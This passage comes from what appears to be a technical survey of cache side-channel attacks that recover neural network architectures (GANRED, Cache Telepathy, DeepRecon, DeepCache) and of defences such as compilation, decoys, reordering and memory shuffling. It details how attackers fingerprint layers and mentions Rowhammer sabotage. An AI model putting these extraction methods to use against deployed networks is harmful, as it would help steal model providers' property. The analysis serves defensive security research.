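Pooling may be an example. A convolution whose filters move in larger steps shrinks an image just as pooling does. Yan and colleagues measured only the sizes of the matrices, so they could not tell the two apart. VGG-16 has four pooling steps between its five groups of convolutional layers. Two possibilities for each would give $2^4 = 16$ candidates, exactly the number that Cache Telepathy leaves. In GANRED, the attacker can run both versions and compare their traces.

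### The arithmetic of searching one layer at a time

Liu and Srivastava allow about 1,400 options for each layer. If the attacker settles each layer before moving on to the next, a network of 16 layers takes

$$16 \times 1{,}400 = 22{,}400 \text{ trials.}$$

If the attacker could only judge complete networks, the options would multiply:

$$1{,}400^{16} \approx 2 \times 10^{50} \text{ combinations.}$$

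A large number of possible architectures is little protection against an attacker who can check each layer separately. The huge baselines for Cache Telepathy come from multiplying together the number of options for each layer. An attacker who searched the layers of VGG-16 in turn, with the options that Yan and colleagues allow (352 for a convolutional layer and 6 for a fully connected one), would need only $13 \times 352 + 3 \times 6 = 4{,}594$ trials.

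Adding unusual options doesn't help much either. If the attacker had to consider every number of filters up to the same maximum, and not just multiples of 64, each convolutional layer would have 64 times as many options. The trials for those layers would increase by the same factor, to about 293,000, which is still practical. However, neighbouring options, such as 100 and 101 filters, would be hard to tell apart by their traces.

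The University of Maryland reports that GANRED's effort grows only linearly with the number of layers. This is true of the number of trials. The running time probably grows faster, because testing the sixteenth layer means running the first fifteen as well, unless the attacker finds a way to skip them. A search that reran every earlier layer would compute

$$1{,}400 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 16) = 190{,}400 \text{ layers.}$$

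If a layer takes a hundredth of a second, a reasonable guess for a desktop processor, and the attacker records each trial 50 times, the recordings would take about 26 hours. That is less than the two GPU days Yan and colleagues allow for training a single candidate.

Searching in turn has a weakness, because the attacker builds every later guess on the earlier ones. If the attacker identifies each layer correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 16 right is $p^{16}$:

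| Accuracy per layer | Chance that all 16 layers are right |
|---|---|
| 99% | 85% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 90% | 19% |

GANRED's exact recoveries suggest that its accuracy per layer was very high under the experiment's conditions, and that modest extra noise could spoil many of them. But noise would protect a network less than this suggests, because a good attacker would keep the second-best option for each layer and return to it if later layers failed to match. A copy with one wrong layer could also still be useful.

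### The conditions of the experiment

In AlexNet and the VGG networks, each layer passes its output only to the next. ResNet's shortcuts break this pattern, as do the similar connections in modern language models. Liu and Srivastava did not show that GANRED can recover networks with these connections. By Yan and colleagues' formula, $L$ layers can be connected in $L \times 2^{L-1}$ ways, or 524,288 ways for 16 layers. The attacker would have to consider these possibilities as well as the layers themselves.

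Shortcuts are unlikely to be a lasting defence, however, because the output of one layer has to fit the input of the next. Liu, Yuan and colleagues recovered layer sizes with an attack other than GANRED, and used them to reduce the possible connections of ResNet18 from over 10⁷ to 80. Anyone who recovered the sizes with GANRED could use the same reasoning.

The machine was also running little else. On a busy cloud server, many other programs compete for the same cache sets, and their activity changes from minute to minute. Averaging removes noise unrelated to the victim, but the attacker might need far more than 50 traces, and activity from another neural network could be especially confusing. How well GANRED would work on such a server is an open question.

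Liu and Srivastava assume that the attacker knows the sizes of the network's input and output. This is a mild assumption for a public service, because customers must know what size of image to send and can usually see how many categories the network distinguishes.

A more demanding assumption is that the attacker can run the same framework as the victim. The attacker must be able to produce traces with the library, though they do not need its source code. Those traces are useful only if the same layer leaves a similar trace in the attacker's program and the victim's. Liu, Yuan and colleagues argue that this condition fails for networks that a compiler has turned into standalone programs. It is easier to meet on services that let customers upload their own networks. Yan and colleagues note that Amazon and Google offered such services, and that an attacker there would look like any other customer.

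Under these conditions, GANRED is good evidence that neither query limits nor private copies of the library hide a sequential network's architecture. However, this evidence comes from one group, and none of the later work cited here reports repeating the experiment. DeepCache independently supports the point about memory, since Liu, Yuan and colleagues used Prime+Probe to recover most layer types and sizes from programs that shared no memory with the attacker's.

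Liu and Srivastava tested GANRED without any general cache defence. The attacker could use the whole last-level cache and had an accurate clock, and no program was looking for signs of Prime+Probe. The experiment therefore supports their remark about countermeasures only for those that restrict queries or remove shared memory. It does not show how GANRED would perform against a defence that changes the cache itself.

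## Hiding the library code

In DeepRecon and Cache Telepathy, the attacker prepares by studying the software that runs the victim's network, so an operator might try to hide that software. Hiding the source code, the text that programmers write, has little effect. Hiding the binary, the machine code that the processor runs, is more useful, and preventing outsiders from running the software is better still. A firm can easily get much of this protection by compiling its network into a standalone program. This seems to stop DeepRecon, Cache Telepathy and GANRED, but not DeepCache, a 2024 attack designed for such programs.

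### Closed source and private binaries

Intel distributes its MKL library as a binary and does not publish the source code. Yan and colleagues traced a matrix multiplication through the binary with a debugger, a tool for following a running program step by step. They identified which routines copy blocks of numbers and which one multiplies them. The routines run in the same pattern as those in the open-source OpenBLAS library. Yan and colleagues also found this pattern by running a cache attack on MKL.

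To find the block sizes, they multiplied larger and larger matrices and noted when the number of rounds increased. If it increased with every 200 extra rows, for example, the blocks would have 200 rows. The results matched the sizes they found by reading the machine code.

Cache Telepathy leaves more candidate architectures for MKL than for OpenBLAS because MKL uses a single-loop routine for small matrices, not because its source is secret. An open-source library with the same routine would presumably leak just as little.

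For DeepRecon, Hong and colleagues chose which functions to monitor by reading TensorFlow's public code. An attacker can't do this with a library that a firm wrote itself and never distributed. The Cache Telepathy attacker would not know its block sizes either. But a fast library is expensive to write, since programmers usually write its innermost routine in assembly language and tune it by hand for the processor. And if a copy leaked, the firm would have to rewrite the library to restore the secret.

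Even a private binary would not necessarily stop GANRED, because the attacker only has to run the library, not read it. The firm would also have to stop outsiders from running their own networks on the library, so it could not sell a cloud service that runs customers' networks.

The attacker could still try to imitate the victim with a public library such as OpenBLAS. Most fast libraries divide matrices in much the same way, so their traces may be similar. None of the work cited here measures how similar they are.

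### Compiling a network into a standalone program

A deep learning compiler produces private code automatically. It turns a trained network into a program that runs only that network. Two well-known examples are TVM, an open-source project that Amazon contributes to, and Glow, which came from Facebook.

Firms use these compilers to make networks faster, not to keep them secret, so any secrecy comes without the slowdown that most defences cause. Liu, Yuan and colleagues write that Amazon and Meta compile networks for Intel processors, and that version 2.0 of the popular framework PyTorch also uses compilation.

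An ordinary framework reads a description of the network and calls the same library routine for every convolution. A compiler instead generates separate code for each layer and stores it in the program file. Liu, Yuan and colleagues argue that compiling the network this way defeats all earlier cache attacks.

- **No shared memory.** The program contains its own code for the arithmetic and loads no common library, so Flush+Reload fails.
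- **No library to study.** The code differs from one network to the next, so an attacker can't find the important routines in advance, as Cache Telepathy requires.
- **No reliable imitation.** The GANRED attacker's trial layers may leave different traces from the victim's, because the compiler optimises each layer to suit the network around it.

A compiler can merge a convolution with the simple function that follows it, then search for the arrangement of the code that runs fastest on a particular processor. As a result, the same convolution can have very different code in two networks. In GANRED, the attacker begins with one-layer networks, and a compiler might treat a layer differently there than inside a 16-layer victim, so the correct guess could look wrong.

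The first two reasons depend on keeping the program file from the attacker. An attacker who had the file could study it directly and would hardly need the cache. Researchers have written at least two decompilers that recover networks from compiled programs, and some of the DeepCache researchers worked on one of them. Compilation therefore protects a network much better if it stays on the operator's server than if customers install it on their own devices.

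Liu, Yuan and colleagues base their claim about GANRED on how compilers work, and report no experiment in which they ran GANRED against a compiled network. Their own attack gives some reason to doubt the claim, because it identifies a victim's layers by comparing them with layers from other networks. This would be impossible if the same layer looked completely different in every program. Compilation probably defeats GANRED's direct comparison of traces, but an attacker might get further by compiling complete candidate networks and comparing their traces with the victim's more cleverly.

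### The pattern that compilers leave

DeepCache exploits the optimisations themselves. Liu, Yuan and colleagues illustrate them with a convolutional layer that has 128 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 by 3 filters, and produces an output of 14 by 14 pixels. The simplest program for this layer uses nested loops that go through every output value, and for each one through every input channel and filter position. That takes

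$$256 \times 14 \times 14 \times 128 \times 3 \times 3 = 57{,}802{,}752$$

multiplications. The simple program is slow because it keeps moving on to new data before it has finished with the data already in the cache.

The compiler splits some of the loops in two. The inner loops do as much work as possible on a small block of data, and the outer loops move from block to block:

| Loop | Steps in the simple program | Outer steps | Inner steps |
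|---|---|---|---|
| Output channels | 256 | 8 | 32 |
| Output width | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Input channels | 128 | 16 | 8 |

The total number of multiplications is the same, but the inner loops now produce a short pattern of cache accesses, which the outer loops repeat. If the layer had 512 output channels and the compiler kept the inner blocks at 32, there would be 16 outer steps instead of 8, and the pattern would repeat twice as many times.

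The compiler chooses these numbers based on the layer's type and size and the network it belongs to, not on the trained weights. Liu, Yuan and colleagues therefore treat the inner pattern and its number of repeats together as a fingerprint of the layer. An attacker who can recognise the fingerprint doesn't need to know which instructions produced it.

### How DeepCache recognises a layer

The attacker first compiles known networks and records their cache traces with Prime+Probe. Each round of measurements gives a row of zeros and ones, with one digit for each monitored cache set. The rows are stacked in order to form a black-and-white picture. The attacker then trains two neural networks on these pictures.

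The first network turns a piece of a trace into a short list of numbers, for instance 128 of them. The attacker wants two noisy recordings of the same layer to give similar lists, and recordings of different layers to give different ones. Let $F(x)$ be the list for trace $x$. The similarity of two traces is the dot product of their lists, which the attacker computes by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Given one trace $x_k$ from each of $n$ known layers, the estimated probability that a new trace $x$ comes from layer $i$ is

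$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{F(x_i)\cdot F(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{F(x_k)\cdot F(x)}}.$$

Suppose the new trace has similarities of 5, 2 and 1 to three known layers. The first layer then gets a probability of $148.4/158.5$, or about 94%. Training adjusts $F$ to raise the probability of the correct layer. $F$ learns to ignore noise because noise differs between two recordings of the same layer.

The second network counts the repeats. It learns to compress each part of a trace and then reconstruct it. Most of the trace lies inside the repeating pattern, so the network learns to reconstruct the pattern well. Boundaries between repeats are rare, so the network reconstructs them badly, and the attacker counts these failures. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes this step as finding the transitions between layers, but in the original design it counts the repeats within one layer.

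Finally, the attacker looks up the pattern and the number of repeats in a database of known layers and takes the closest match. To cover a new kind of layer, the attacker adds a record to the database.

### The experiment

Liu, Yuan and colleagues tested DeepCache on an Intel Core i7-9700K, a desktop processor with a 12-megabyte LLC and a 32-kilobyte L1 data cache for each core. Because L1 is private to each core, an attacker who monitors it has to run on the same core as the victim, which is harder to arrange in a cloud than sharing an LLC.

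They took 372 layers and similar operations from 30 image classifiers in the ONNX Zoo, a public collection of networks. They kept the two victim networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, out of the training data, and compiled everything with both TVM and Glow. For the LLC attack they monitored 64 neighbouring cache sets, chosen at random from the 1,024 they counted, because monitoring all of them would have taken too long.

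The results below are the shares of layer types and hyperparameters that the attack recovered. Hyperparameters are the numbers that define a layer, such as its filter size and number of channels. VGG16 has 68 hyperparameters and ResNet18 has 86.

| Compiler and victim | Layer types from L1 | Layer types from LLC | Hyperparameters from L1 | Hyperparameters from LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVM, ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 96.2% | 92.6% |
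| TVM, VGG16 | 88.2% | 100% | 89.5% | 100% |
| Glow, ResNet18 | 94.4% | 100% | 71.9% | 100% |
| Glow, VGG16 | 81.3% | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |

Through the LLC, the attacker recovered 92.6% to 100% of the hyperparameters, leaving few errors. One mistake among 21 layers, for example, would give a score of 95.2%. Some mistakes are also easy to correct, because each layer's output has to fit the next layer's input. The researchers checked the L1 results by hand and found they could fix 8 of 11 errors this way.

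DeepCache does not directly recover how the layers connect, but the sizes it recovers narrow the possibilities to 16 for VGG16 and 80 for ResNet18.

Compilation blocked attacks that relied on a library, but it does not stop an adaptive attacker, at least for networks like these, because researchers have since developed an attack that relies on the compiler.

### Why poorly optimised code hid more from L1

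The Glow results from L1 are the weakest in the table, particularly for the hyperparameters of ResNet18. Liu, Yuan and colleagues traced most of the L1 errors to convolutions that Glow had optimised badly. In one example, the inner loop runs 512 times and reads two new cache lines of 64 bytes each time. That adds up to

$$512 \times 2 \times 64 \text{ bytes} = 64 \text{ kilobytes},$$

twice what the L1 cache can hold. The loop fills the cache after 256 rounds, then overwrites everything in the next 256. A round of Prime+Probe is slow, taking thousands of clock cycles, and by the time the attacker measures the cache, the victim has used every set. Each row of the picture then looks the same, whatever the layer.

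The same 64 kilobytes occupy only about half a percent of the 12-megabyte LLC. The victim does not access most of that cache between measurements, so the attacker can still see which sets the victim used and when. With Glow, the LLC attack produced no errors.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues attribute the better results to the LLC's larger number of sets, which can hold more information about the program. However, the attacker monitored only 64 LLC sets, as many as the processor's L1 data cache has. The more likely reason is that the victim did not keep overwriting the monitored LLC sets.

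An operator can't rely on the L1 result, because the attacker can switch to the LLC and improvements to Glow could bring the L1 pattern back. The protection was a side effect of inefficient code, unlike a defence that deliberately reduces a library's optimisation to disguise its work.

### How far the result extends

DeepCache chooses the closest layer in its database, so it can't correctly identify a layer whose size the database lacks. The choice of test networks therefore matters. The ONNX Zoo also contains VGG-19, which has the same layer sizes as VGG-16 but more layers. Unless the researchers also removed VGG-19, the attacker had already seen almost every layer of the victim in a different arrangement. The test shows that DeepCache can recognise familiar layers in an unfamiliar program, but it provides much less evidence about networks with unusual layer sizes.

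An attacker could respond by compiling many more layers. Yan and colleagues allow 352 combinations of filter count and filter size, so with 32 possible numbers of input channels, there are 11,264 convolutional layers for each image size. Compiling that many is tedious but possible. But many of them would resemble one another, and Liu, Yuan and colleagues don't report how accuracy changes as the database grows. They also don't give a separate error rate for dividing the trace of a whole run into layers, which an attacker would have to do before identifying any layer.

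The experiment covers three main types of layer: convolutional, fully connected and pooling. Liu, Yuan and colleagues expect the method to work for other types, since nearly all layers make heavy, regular use of memory. They point out that compilers break older language-processing designs, such as LSTMs, into fully connected layers. The method could plausibly work for modern language models too, because most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication, but all the tested networks were image classifiers.

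The researchers also assume that the attacker can run the victim's network at will, which is realistic for a public service. Runs that other customers trigger might also work, as long as the attacker can tell when each run begins.

Of the attack's assumptions, the easiest for an operator to upset is that the attacker knows the compiler and has a copy. Liu, Yuan and colleagues consider this reasonable because most deep learning compilers are open source and cloud providers advertise the ones they use. Only a few compilers are in wide use, so an attacker could build a database for each. But an operator could privately modify TVM so that it divided the loops differently. This would take far less work than writing a secret library, since the compiler would still generate the code. The change might spoil the attacker's database, or DeepCache might be robust to it. None of the work cited here tests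 this, or even whether a database made with one version of TVM works against another.

### Further uses of a recovered layout

Compilation also gives the weights some incidental protection, which DeepCache reduces. Compilers rearrange the weights in memory so that the processor can work on several at once. An attacker who copied them from memory by other means would get them in an unfamiliar order. DeepCache identifies the arrangement as well as the layer, with 91.9% to 100% accuracy through the LLC, but it does not recover the weights themselves.

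*The Devil is in the (Micro-) Architectures*, a conference talk by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), connects DeepCache to sabotage. Their other attack uses Rowhammer, a hardware fault in which heavy use of one part of memory changes bits in another. The attacker needs to know the victim's architecture but not its weights. Changing randomly chosen bits in a compiled network's code ruined its accuracy about 2% of the time. The success rate rose to 70% when the researchers first searched similar programs of their own for vulnerable bits. On real machines, they had to change about 1.4 bits on average to succeed. This gives operators of compiled networks another reason to keep the architecture secret.

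### Defences that Liu, Yuan and colleagues suggest

Liu, Yuan and colleagues expect general cache defences to stop DeepCache, because it works from an ordinary Prime+Probe trace, but they did not test any. They note that cloud customers usually can't install these defences, which require changes to the operating system or the hardware. They do not suggest hiding more of the code.

The researchers consider two changes that customers could make to the program itself. One hides each memory access among several random ones. In a simulation it protected the network, but the program made at least six times as many cache accesses. The other adds code that touches every cache set the network has left unused, so that all traces look like the featureless ones from Glow. This second change is only a proposal. The researchers found that Glow's traces were featureless in L1 but not in the LLC, so the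 extra code would have to cover the LLC as well.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, published in July 2026, still describes compiler-generated patterns as an exploitable weakness. None of the later work cited here repeats the DeepCache experiment or reports a working defence designed for compiled networks.

### What each attack requires

Hiding the library's code has changed how attackers prepare, but it has not removed the cache trace. DeepRecon and Cache Telepathy require knowledge of the code, whereas GANRED and DeepCache require only software that behaves like the victim's.

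| Attack | Queries from the attacker | Shared memory | Knowledge of library code | Same framework or compiler | Shared cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRecon | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, the same shared copy of the framework | Yes |
| Cache Telepathy | Not for the trace, but needed to test the remaining candidates | Only with Flush+Reload | Yes, though the binary is enough | Yes, a copy to study | Yes |
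| GANRED | No, if other customers use the network | No | No | Yes, a framework the attacker can run | Yes |
| DeepCache | Assumed, with any input | No | No | Yes, the compiler | Yes, either the LLC or the L1 cache of a shared core |

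## Changing the computation to disguise its cache use

An operator who can't hide the library code can change what the network does when it runs, so that its trace no longer matches its architecture. Researchers have proposed running decoy networks, inserting extra layers, doing the arithmetic in a random order and moving data around in memory. Several of these disguises slow the network by less than half. However, none of the work cited here tests a disguise on a shared CPU against a cache attacker who has adapted the attack to it.

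### Secret data and secret programs

Cryptographers protect keys from cache attacks by writing constant-time code, in which neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on the secret. If a decryption program does an extra multiplication whenever a bit of the key is 1, an attacker who can tell when it multiplies can work out the key. A constant-time version multiplies for every bit and discards the result if the bit is 0, so every key leaves the same trace.

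This works because the program is public and only the key is secret. All keys of the same length can go through the same steps.

In a neural network, the weights correspond to a cryptographic key and the architecture to the program. Hong and colleagues found that matrix multiplication runs the same way whatever the weights are, so it already has the property cryptographers want. It still leaks the architecture, because larger networks do more multiplication.

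Constant-time code would help with the steps that do depend on weights. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack that recovers weights from partial records of a network's memory accesses, even when the network runs inside an enclave. Developers have hardened cryptographic libraries against such attacks but have given less attention to neural network libraries. Activation functions are the simple functions that a network applies to each layer's output. Rewriting them in constant time should hide the weights from this kind of attack, but an attacker could still count how often the network calls them.

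### One shape for every network

To hide the architecture as thoroughly as constant-time code hides a key, a provider would have to make every network follow the same steps. Suppose the provider runs two fully connected networks, one wide and one deep:

| Network | Its own layers | Multiplications per input | Multiplications in a common shape | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 2 layers of 1,024 by 1,024 | 2,097,152 | 8,388,608 | 4 times |
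| Deep | 8 layers of 256 by 256 | 524,288 | 8,388,608 | 16 times |

The common shape needs eight layers of 1,024 by 1,024, because it must be as deep as one network and as wide as the other. The provider fills the unused part of each weight matrix with zeros, and gives the wide network six extra layers that pass their input on unchanged. Both networks still give the right answers, but even the larger one takes four times as much computation as before. The processor must carry out the multiplications by zero too, because skipping them would bring back the leak.

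Hiding a network among all plausible architectures would cost far more. Yan and colleagues allow up to 2,048 filters in a convolutional layer, each up to 11 pixels wide. If a layer has 64 input channels and 64 filters of 3 by 3, padding it to the maximum multiplies the work by

$$\frac{2{,}048}{64} \times \frac{2{,}048}{64} \times \frac{11^2}{3^2} \approx 13{,}800.$$

A provider could compromise by using a few common shapes. If 32 equally likely networks share four shapes, with eight networks to each, the trace reveals 2 bits instead of 5. Recording more runs would not help the attacker distinguish networks in the same group, because their traces differ only in noise. The overhead would be acceptable if the networks in each group were already similar in size.

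### Decoys and extra layers

Hong and colleagues wanted defences that need no new hardware or operating system changes, so they worked within TensorFlow. In one defence, the operator runs a very small network, a TinyNet, alongside the real one. Flush+Reload shows that some program called the convolution function, but not which program, so the attacker's count includes calls from both networks.

The researchers trained TinyNets while ResNet50 was running and attacked ResNet50 with DeepRecon. The table gives the attacker's average counts for some operations. A ReLU is a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

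| | True count | No decoy | Decoy with one convolution | Decoy with two convolutions, two ReLUs and a merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutions | 53 | 54.5 | 368.75 | 414.55 |
| ReLUs | 49 | 48.9 | 47.05 | 715.10 |
| Merges | 16 | 16 | 687.75 | 782.25 |
| Max pooling steps | 1 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Total errors, all operations | | 2.9 | 1,282 | 2,211 |
| Seconds per inference | | 17.88 | 23.79 | 26.26 |

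The decoys slowed the network by 33% to 47%, but the slowdown may be different in a real service. The measured time of 17.88 seconds is surprisingly long for ResNet50 to process one image, even on a laptop, so it may include something besides the network's own arithmetic.

The error totals make the defence look stronger than it is, because they measure the error of an attacker who believes every count. With the simplest decoy, the attacker's count of ReLUs was still off by only about two, and Hong and colleagues had found this count the most useful clue for telling networks apart. An attacker who used only the plausible counts would still have a good chance of recognising ResNet50.

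The larger decoy also hides the ReLUs, but it would reveal when it was active through calls to a function that runs only during training. DeepRecon monitors that function, and the TinyNets were training while the victim was not. An operator could fix this by running the decoy without training it.

An attacker who averages many runs is harder to defend against. They could measure the decoy by itself while the victim is idle, then subtract its average contribution. The larger decoy adds about 360 convolutions to the count. Suppose this number typically varies by 50 from one run to the next. Averaging 100 runs would reduce the error to about $50/\sqrt{100} = 5$, easily small enough to distinguish ResNet50 from ResNet101, which has roughly twice as many convolutions. Hong and colleagues suggest that the operator could keep changing the decoy, which would make the subtraction harder, but they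 did not test this.

Their other defence changes the network itself. The operator can insert extra layers at random places, choosing layers whose output is the same size as their input so that everything still fits together. In a ResNet, the operator can also split up the shortcuts. A block with a shortcut turns its input $x$ into $x + f(x)$, so two blocks in a row compute

$$x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big).$$

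The program can compute the parts of this sum as separate paths, in a random order, so the attacker no longer sees the usual sequence of blocks. This repeats some work, because $f_1(x)$ appears in more than one path.

Hong and colleagues disguised the first 3 of ResNet50's 16 blocks and described the resulting protection as marginal. DeepRecon's errors rose to 29 out of 173 operations, and the running time rose by 34%, to 24.03 seconds. The other 13 blocks were left undisguised for the attacker to recognise, and disguising all 16 would almost triple the running time if it kept rising at the same rate.

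Extra layers have another weakness if they stay the same from run to run. An attacker who recovers the whole disguised architecture can still use it to train a good substitute. The disguise is more useful for hiding which public network a developer started from.

### Doing the arithmetic in a random order

Telepathic Headache, a defence that Chabanne and colleagues proposed in 2021, changes the order of a network's computations but not the layers themselves. *Software protections for artificial neural networks*, a thesis that includes the same idea, explains that attacks on the architecture rely on the layers running one after another. The defence breaks this pattern by starting each layer before the previous one has finished.

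For example, suppose layer A has six outputs, A1 to A6, and each output of layer B depends on three neighbouring outputs of A. An ordinary library computes all of A and then all of B, so the attacker can count six steps and learn the size of A. A depth-first program moves on to B as soon as it can:

| Order | Steps |
|---|---|
| Layer by layer | A1 A2 A3 A4 A5 A6 B1 B2 B3 B4 |
| Depth-first | A1 A2 A3 B1 A4 B2 A5 B3 A6 B4 |
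| Depth-first with randomness | A2 A1 A4 A3 B1 A5 B2 B3 A6 B4 |

The plain depth-first order hides the size of A but shows the attacker that the filter is three wide, because three steps come before B1. Adding randomness makes the filter's width harder to infer as well.

Chabanne and colleagues apply this to matrix multiplication by varying the sides of the blocks between 32 and 64 numbers. In one pair of neighbouring layers in VGG-16, the later layer can start after 74 to 292 block multiplications in the earlier one, depending on block size. Other filter widths give overlapping ranges, so one count can match several widths. They calculate that this would leave an attacker using Cache Telepathy with 2²² candidates for VGG-16 instead of 16.

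That is about 4.2 million candidates. At $144 each, training them all would cost about $600 million instead of $2,300. The result is less impressive in terms of information, because the trace still supplies about 20 of the original 42 bits. An attacker would also first try any public networks among the candidates, which include VGG-16.

The calculation concerns only candidates, so it leaves out any effect on speed. Matrix libraries order their work to make good use of the cache, and a random order could lose some of that benefit.

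The attacker can also still learn the total amount of work, because the defence reorders the multiplications without adding any. Repeated runs may reveal more. In the example above, the number of A steps before B1 varies with the random order but is never less than three. If the program draws a new order for each run, an attacker who watches enough runs will eventually see this minimum. Random block sizes complicate this, but two filter widths with overlapping ranges can still have different averages.

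### Whether reordering stops GANRED

Liu and colleagues take the view in their 2022 survey that Telepathic Headache can't mitigate GANRED, but they cite no experiment to support this, and none of the work cited here reports one.

There is a reason to doubt their conclusion. Telepathic Headache makes layers overlap, whereas GANRED's layer-by-layer search depends on their running one after another. If three layers overlapped so much that the attacker had to guess them together, there would be

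$$1{,}400^3 \approx 2.7 \text{ billion}$$

combinations to try, whereas guessing the three separately takes 4,200 trials.

But an attacker who knew about the defence could imitate it. If the attacker's trial networks also used a random order, their average trace should resemble the victim's when the architectures match. The beginning of the trace would still depend mainly on the first few layers, so the attacker might be able to work forwards from there. Liu and colleagues are right that the defence wasn't designed to stop GANRED, but whether it would is an open question.

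### Coarser blocks and smaller matrices

Yan and colleagues suggest removing one optimisation from the matrix library so that its cache use reveals less. In the first round of one loop, the library works through part of the matrix in small sub-blocks, which an attacker can count to measure a dimension precisely. Without the sub-blocks, the attacker can measure it only coarsely. Yan and colleagues rule out removing the larger blocks as well, because multiplication without any blocks uses the cache badly.

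They expected the slowdown to be tolerable but did not measure it. They also acknowledge that a much more detailed analysis of timing might still recover the dimensions, and simple arithmetic suggests how. The time for a convolutional layer is roughly proportional to its number of multiplications,

$$D_{i+1} \times D_i R^2 \times WH,$$

where $D_{i+1}$ is the number of filters, $D_i$ the number of input channels, $R$ the filter width and $WH$ the size of the output. Suppose the attacker knows the input channels and output size and times a layer that really has 128 filters of 3 by 3. Then $D_{i+1}R^2$ is $128 \times 9 = 1{,}152$. With a timing error of up to 5%, the attacker learns that it lies between 1,094 and 1,210.

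Under Yan and colleagues' assumptions, the number of filters is a multiple of 64 and the width is between 1 and 11. Only two of the 352 combinations fit:

- 128 filters of 3 by 3, which is correct
- 1,152 filters of 1 by 1

Real libraries run faster on some matrix shapes than others, so the attacker would have to calibrate the timing by running known layers. The assumption about multiples of 64 also helps the attacker a good deal. The time each layer takes can still reveal much of the detail that coarser blocks hide, and disguising that time requires extra work.

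The other suggestion is to use smaller matrices, because the trace gives only a range for dimensions that are small compared with the blocks. Yan and colleagues propose shrinking them by quantisation, which stores each number with less precision. This should protect the last few layers of a convolutional network, where the matrices are already fairly small, but not layers with many filters and inputs.

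Quantisation may help less than they suggest. It shrinks the memory a matrix occupies but doesn't change its number of rows. The attacker sees less detail only if the library uses the smaller numbers to work in larger blocks. A library that kept its old block sizes would presumably leak as much as before. Inefficient code isn't a dependable disguise either. Glow's badly optimised layers hid more from an attacker who monitored the L1 cache, but not from one who monitored the last-level cache.

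### Shuffling data in memory

Another group of defences hides which memory addresses a network uses. *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, 2019) presents one designed against a different attacker, who can't see inside the processor but can watch its traffic with the main memory. This attacker sees the address and time of every access, and whether it is a read or a write.

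An attacker who can see which memory addresses are read and written can recover a network's architecture. Each layer writes its output to memory and the next layer reads it, so the first read of a newly written address marks the boundary between the two layers. The attacker counts the addresses on each side of the boundary to find the sizes of the inputs, outputs and filters, then solves equations to find the layers that fit those sizes.

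Oblivious RAM, an established cryptographic technique, completely hides the pattern of memory accesses by surrounding each access with others. The number of accesses needed in place of each original one grows at least with the logarithm of the memory size. For a million addresses, it is about 20, which is too slow for a network that reads large amounts of data.

Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava combine three cheaper techniques:

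- **Oblivious shuffling.** Near each boundary, the processor reads a group of values from memory in address order, encrypts them, and writes them back in a secret new order. The observer always sees the same reads and writes, and can't tell which value is now at which address.
- **Address randomisation.** When a developer compiles the network, the compiler scatters all its data across memory, so the observer can't distinguish inputs, outputs and weights by their position.
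- **Dummy accesses.** The processor reads and writes every shuffled address once, whether the network needs it or not. The observer's counts become upper limits instead of exact numbers.

The researchers tested the defence on simulated memory traces from four small networks of four to eight layers. Without it, the attack left between one and eight possible structures. They then redesigned the attack for someone who knew which techniques were in use, so they did consider an adaptive attacker. Each time the researchers doubled the maximum number of addresses in a shuffle, the number of possible structures grew by a roughly constant factor, and so did the number of sets of equations to solve. The cost in extra memory accesses also grew:

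| Addresses per shuffle, at most | Average overhead | Range across the four networks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.5% | 1.8% to 9.3% |
| 128 | 11.2% | 3.1% to 26.4% |
| 256 | 16.6% | 6.8% to 38.0% |
| 512 | 39.3% | 17.2% to 87.6% |

These figures measure memory accesses, not time. They also leave out the overhead of encryption, which the researchers consider small because most processors have special circuits for it.

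### What the shuffle would do to a cache trace

The defence would probably give much less protection against a cache attacker, partly because it moves data but not code. The network would still make the same sequence of calls to the functions that DeepRecon and Cache Telepathy monitor.

The shuffle also relies on private memory inside the processor, where it can rearrange values unseen. On an ordinary CPU, that memory would probably be the cache, which the attacker observes. Prime+Probe can't identify individual values, but the attacker might learn part of the secret order, which the security analysis assumes is hidden.

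The shuffles could even help an attacker find the layers. A network with $L$ layers needs $L-1$ shuffles, one at each boundary between layers. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava assume that their memory observer can recognise a shuffle. If a cache attacker can too, the shuffles would reveal the number of layers and approximately when each one starts.

Uncertainty about the exact boundary matters a great deal to an attacker who observes memory, because the equations have to balance exactly, but it hardly matters to one who measures time. An early layer of VGG-16 writes about 3.2 million outputs, so shuffling 512 addresses creates very little uncertainty about how long the layer takes.

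Address randomisation would change which cache sets the network uses, but not how much of the cache it fills. Kosasih (2023) found that most secure cache designs stop attackers from targeting particular sets but are vulnerable to attacks on overall occupancy, which work just as well. His thesis is about hardware, not the layout of a network's data, but the same distinction applies here. GANRED in particular relies on the overall trace.

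Dummy accesses would add activity to that trace, but an attacker could reproduce a fixed pattern of them in trial networks or average out random ones over many runs. Liu and Srivastava seem not to have considered their 2019 defence a solution to cache attacks, since they wrote in the GANRED paper a year later that no effective countermeasure existed.

### Architecture obfuscation since 2021

*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) combines several disguises in one tool. It can split a layer into parallel branches, make a layer wider than necessary, choose which neighbouring operations to merge, and restrict how the compiler arranges loops. Rakin, one of the researchers, later wrote the Computer Architecture Today article.

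With these changes, ResNet-18 appeared to be a completely different network, with a difference of 44 layers, and ran only 2% slower. In another test, also with a 2% slowdown, a convolutional layer with 64 input and 128 output channels became one with 207 and 93. These are presumably the numbers an attacker would infer, because a layer with only 93 output channels can't produce the original 128.

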